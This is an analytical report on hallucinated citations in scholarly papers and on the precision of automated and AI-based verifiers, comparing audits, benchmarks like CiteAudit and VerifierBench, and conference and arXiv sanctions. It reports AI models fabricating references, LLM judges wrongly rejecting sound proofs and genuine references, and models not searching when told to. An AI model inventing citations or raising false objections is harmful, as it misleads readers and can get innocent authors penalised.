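Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references, and their program matched 95.1% on the first pass. A language model then removed web pages and other non-academic sources and corrected badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers looked those up in Google Scholar. Many of the references still unmatched came from papers published before ChatGPT, so a failed search did not by itself prove fabrication. The researchers therefore treated the unmatched rate before language models as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess over it.

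By August 2025, the excess was 1.91% of references on SSRN, a repository for social science and law, 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv. Extending the trend to December gives the estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025. The method cannot identify which references are hallucinated. It also assumes that the ordinary error rate stayed constant after 2022, when it could no longer be observed. The excess was larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports the researchers' view that it comes from AI hallucination.

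Badalova and Mayr report that a *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues covered 125.6 million references in PubMed Central and checked the 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 checked. But Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone.

Part of the gap arises because the *Lancet* audit checked only references with identifiers, which invented works are less likely to have. The audit also averages over several years in which fabrication increased. According to the librarian Aaron Tay, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabrication in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

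Both audits are conservative in other ways. Zhao and colleagues accept any reference whose title exists, so a real title with invented authors passes. Neither audit includes papers that moderators or editors had already rejected. The estimated share was 2.2% by August 2025 in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, so a verifier that screens submissions may encounter more fabricated references than one that checks published papers.

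Some audits count papers rather than individual references, which is easy to miss because both report percentages. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), by the team behind HalluCiteChecker, found hallucinated citations in 2.59% of the 2025 papers it examined from computational linguistics conferences, up from 0.28% in 2024. A paper counts if at least one of its references is fabricated, so the share of fabricated references is far lower.

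The table applies HALLMARK's error rates to several shares.

| Source of the share | Faulty references | Precision, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Precision, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' assumption | 2% | 16% | 35% |
| SSRN, August 2025 | 1.91% | 16% | 34% |
| arXiv, August 2025 | 0.39% | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| *Lancet* audit | 0.0042% | 0.04% | 0.1% |

These figures are rough because HALLMARK's faulty entries include real works with wrong details, which the audits mostly leave out. A screener who also looks for wrong venues will encounter more faults, so a larger share of the flags will be correct.

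### An audit whose flags were all wrong

Audits can count false alarms as fabrications. In January 2026, a preprint reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. Its author withdrew that figure in November. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, traced the 939 citations that the original program had classified as phantoms and found that none was fabricated.

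The program extracted the references from PDFs. Where the PDF text had lost the space after a DOI, the program joined the DOI to the next words, looked up the combined string and recorded the identifier as invented. Other "references" appear to have been pieces of tables and captions. The program also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the fabrications that İlter later found.

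The new audit used the authors' source files instead. It found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Its automatic first pass flagged 49 references, five of which were fabrications, so it caught 38% of the fabrications. Its false alarm rate was only 0.5%, a tenth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's on HALLMARK, but nine in ten flags were wrong. The program classified the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles were close to those of real works.

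İlter had to judge 326 references to find the 13 fabricated ones, or about 25 for each fabrication. The count of 13 may be low, because nobody reviewed the 8,645 references that the program had verified by itself. İlter prepared the verdicts with help from Claude, and no second person checked them.

### CiteAudit inside and outside the controlled set

A false alarm rate measured on one collection of references may not hold on another. *CiteAudit* tested its own verifier and several others on two collections. The controlled set contains 2,500 fakes made by altering real references, and the real-world set contains 467 faulty references found in papers.

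The *CiteAudit* verifier extracts each reference from the PDF and looks for it among references it has already verified. If it finds no match, it searches the web, and a judge compares the resulting pages with the reference. If the reference is still unconfirmed, the verifier searches scholarly sources such as Google Scholar before a final judgement.

| Verifier | Controlled: fakes caught (of 2,500) | Controlled: genuine flagged (of 3,586) | Real-world: fakes caught (of 467) | Real-world: genuine flagged (of 2,889) |
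|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 2,428 | 136 | 444 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,284 | 0 | 366 | 1,379 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,879 | 511 | 351 | 412 |
| GPTZero | 1,809 | 623 | 338 | 1,358 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,475 | 3,364 | 349 | 756 |

GPT-5.2's false alarm rate was much higher on the real-world set than on the controlled set, while CiteAudit's rose only slightly. On the controlled set, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the fakes and flagged no genuine references. CiteAudit caught 97% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine references. On the real-world set, GPT-5.2 caught only 78% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine references, compared with 95% and 5.2% for CiteAudit.

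Chance cannot explain GPT-5.2's jump in false alarms. It raised none in 3,586 references, which puts its long-run rate for that kind of reference below about 0.1%, so the real-world references must differ in some way that affects its judgments. The researchers point to noise and incomplete details. They also found that commercial models do not reliably search when told to. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-alarm rate fell from 94% to 26%, so real-world references are not harder for every model.

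The paper argues that its controlled set is realistic because GPTZero's detector caught 72.4% of the fakes in both sets. That comparison leaves out GPTZero's false alarm rate, which rose from 17% to 47% between the sets. A set of planted errors can therefore be a poor guide to a verifier's false alarm rate even when it predicts the detection rate well.

The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* gives different results for CiteAudit, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. In those results, CiteAudit caught all 2,500 controlled fakes but also flagged 167 genuine references, and it caught all 467 natural fakes but also flagged 100 genuine references. The system in the article ran on a Qwen model, while the current version uses Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, which may explain the change.

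On the real-world set, where 14% of references are faulty, 75% of CiteAudit's flags were right. On arXiv, where an estimated 0.39% of references are faulty, about 7% of flags would be right at the same error rates.

### Judges that are too strict

Proofs by language models are wrong much more often than their references are fake, so a verifier of proofs can tolerate more false alarms than a verifier of references. On VerifierBench, GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs and 21.1% of valid ones. At these rates, if half of a solver's proofs are invalid, 78% of the verifier's rejections are correct. If the solver improves until only 5% of its proofs are invalid, about 15% of the rejections are correct.

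In the extreme case, DeepSeek-V3 rejected every sound proof in one experiment from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. If a verifier rejects every proof, its precision is p, the share of bad proofs.

The proofs in that study use a stripped-down logical language, and a program can check every step. They contain no disputable conventions or customary omissions, so any objection to a sound proof is a mistake. On VerifierBench, by contrast, most false alarms occurred because the judge demanded a reason that mathematicians normally leave out. Telling a judge about a field's conventions may prevent those false alarms, but it will not stop the judge from reporting errors that do not exist.

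The same study found that models often make a faulty inference in their own proofs, then reject that inference when given it in isolation. Some models also reversed their verdict halfway through an answer. A strict verdict may therefore reflect how the step was presented as much as its content.

False alarms accumulate when a verifier checks every step separately. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently, and the verifier rejects a proof if any step fails. The verifier would reject 45% of sound proofs with 30 steps (1 − 0.98³⁰). Reducing that to 5% would require a judge that wrongly rejects only about one sound step in 600.

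### What the remedies cost

The table shows how four ways of handling database searches would perform on 10,000 references if 39 were fake, which is the estimated share on arXiv. It uses the rates the methods achieved on HALLMARK.

| Method | Fakes flagged (of 39) | Sound references flagged (of 9,961) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any of three databases has no match | 33 | 7,262 |
| Flag only if none has a match | 10 | 488 |
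| Bibtex-updater, undecided cases passed | 32 | 508 |
| Cascade with a second stage | 39 | 369 |

Flagging a work only when it is missing from all three databases removes more than 90% of the false alarms, but also most of the detections. The loss of detections would be smaller for wholly invented works, because the rule is based only on missing titles.

When a tool gives no verdict on a reference, it leaves the checking to a person. The rates for bibtex-updater imply that it gave no verdict on about 17% of HALLMARK's faulty references and 10% of the sound ones. In the example, it would leave about 950 sound references and 7 fakes undecided. Checking all of them to find 7 fakes is a poor use of time, so a screener might let them pass and accept the misses.

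A second stage can also recheck flags, but the HALLMARK cascade does not do this for firm verdicts from its first stage. Suppose another check confirmed 95% of the cascade's correct flags and 5% of its wrong ones. About 37 correct flags and 18 wrong ones would remain, and precision would rise from 9.5% to 67%. The gain is this large only if the added check can recognise valid references that the cascade could not. If both search the same databases, both will wrongly flag a real paper that is missing from them. İlter's audit included a second pass that compared authors. Of the 67 references that this pass marked as most suspicious, four were fabricated.

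For proofs, a filter like Theoria's, which overrules pedantic objections, serves a similar purpose. If such a filter removed 80% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's wrong rejections and 10% of its correct ones, precision would rise from 15% to 45% when 5% of proofs are invalid, while the detection rate would fall from 73% to 66%. These filter rates are invented, but precision rises whenever the filter removes a larger share of the wrong rejections than of the correct ones.

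Human review is the most reliable remedy, but it takes the most work. At arXiv's share of fakes, a reviewer would look up about ten references flagged by the cascade for each fake. Where fakes are rarer still, the reviewer may find none. Tay ran 100 references from two academic AI search tools through a checker and examined the seven it marked most suspicious. All seven cited real works but had faults such as a missing DOI or the title of a different version.

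### How conferences and arXiv act on flags

ICLR's retrospective (2026) describes a checker that compared the references in submissions with several databases and web search results. The chairs acknowledge "a significant false positive rate" without giving a number. For example, the checker would flag a real paper cited under a translation of its non-English title. Area chairs reviewed the flags and the program chairs then rechecked them all, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference without further review, but authors could appeal.

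ICLR had 19,525 valid submissions. If each had 30 references, the average for arXiv papers in Zhao and colleagues' audit, a verifier as good as the HALLMARK cascade would wrongly flag more than 21,000 references. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one reference in about two thirds of entirely sound papers, so a rule that rejected papers on a flag alone would reject most of the sound submissions.

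ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, checked citations after accepting papers. According to a statement by the ACL 2026 program chairs, the final checks found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent works. An automated system flagged the papers, and senior committee members confirmed the problems. The chairs then rejected the papers, whether a person or a model had written the references, and acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. According to an update, the papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

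GPTZero announced that its detector would check every reference in every submission to EMNLP, a related conference, and that senior committee members would review the flags. Any "unverifiable" reference may lead to rejection and bar all the paper's authors from EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. "Unverifiable" is a looser standard than "nonexistent". A hurried reviewer might fail to verify some of the 19 real works that İlter found missing from the databases.

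arXiv penalizes authors with a one-year suspension. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to nonexistent papers or leftover comments from a model. An algorithm identifies suspect papers, and readers can report others. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal.

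Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media that after the suspension, any later submission must first be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue. But Sigurðsson says this condition applies in some cases and typically ends after three such papers.

### The cost of a false accusation

Kim and colleagues call a flag "an accusation against a named author". If reviewers wrongly uphold it, the author can lose a publication at ICLR or ACL, or a year of access to arXiv. Co-authors who did not work on the reference list can also be penalized, since arXiv typically holds everyone who consented to a submission responsible for it.

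Human review makes such mistakes rare but may not eliminate them. If the reviewers of a conference like ICLR wrongly confirmed one in a thousand of 21,000 false flags, about 21 real references would count as fabricated, and each could get a paper rejected. HALLMARK mislabelled 52 real papers despite a careful search for fakes.

Databases cover workshop papers, theses and technical reports poorly, and a search can miss a work if its title has been translated. Authors who cite such works will therefore face more false flags than authors who cite only well-known papers from large conferences. An identifier or a link to the original helps a reviewer clear these flags.

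The precision a flag needs before anyone acts on it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong accusation does C units of harm and acting on a real fabrication prevents B units, acting is worthwhile only when precision is above C/(B + C). Someone who considers a wrong accusation 20 times as bad as a missed fake therefore needs a precision of about 95%. If fabricated references are as common as they are on arXiv, a verifier that detects 99% of them would reach that precision only if it wrongly flagged fewer than one sound reference in 5,000, whereas the HALLMARK cascade wrongly flags about one in 27.
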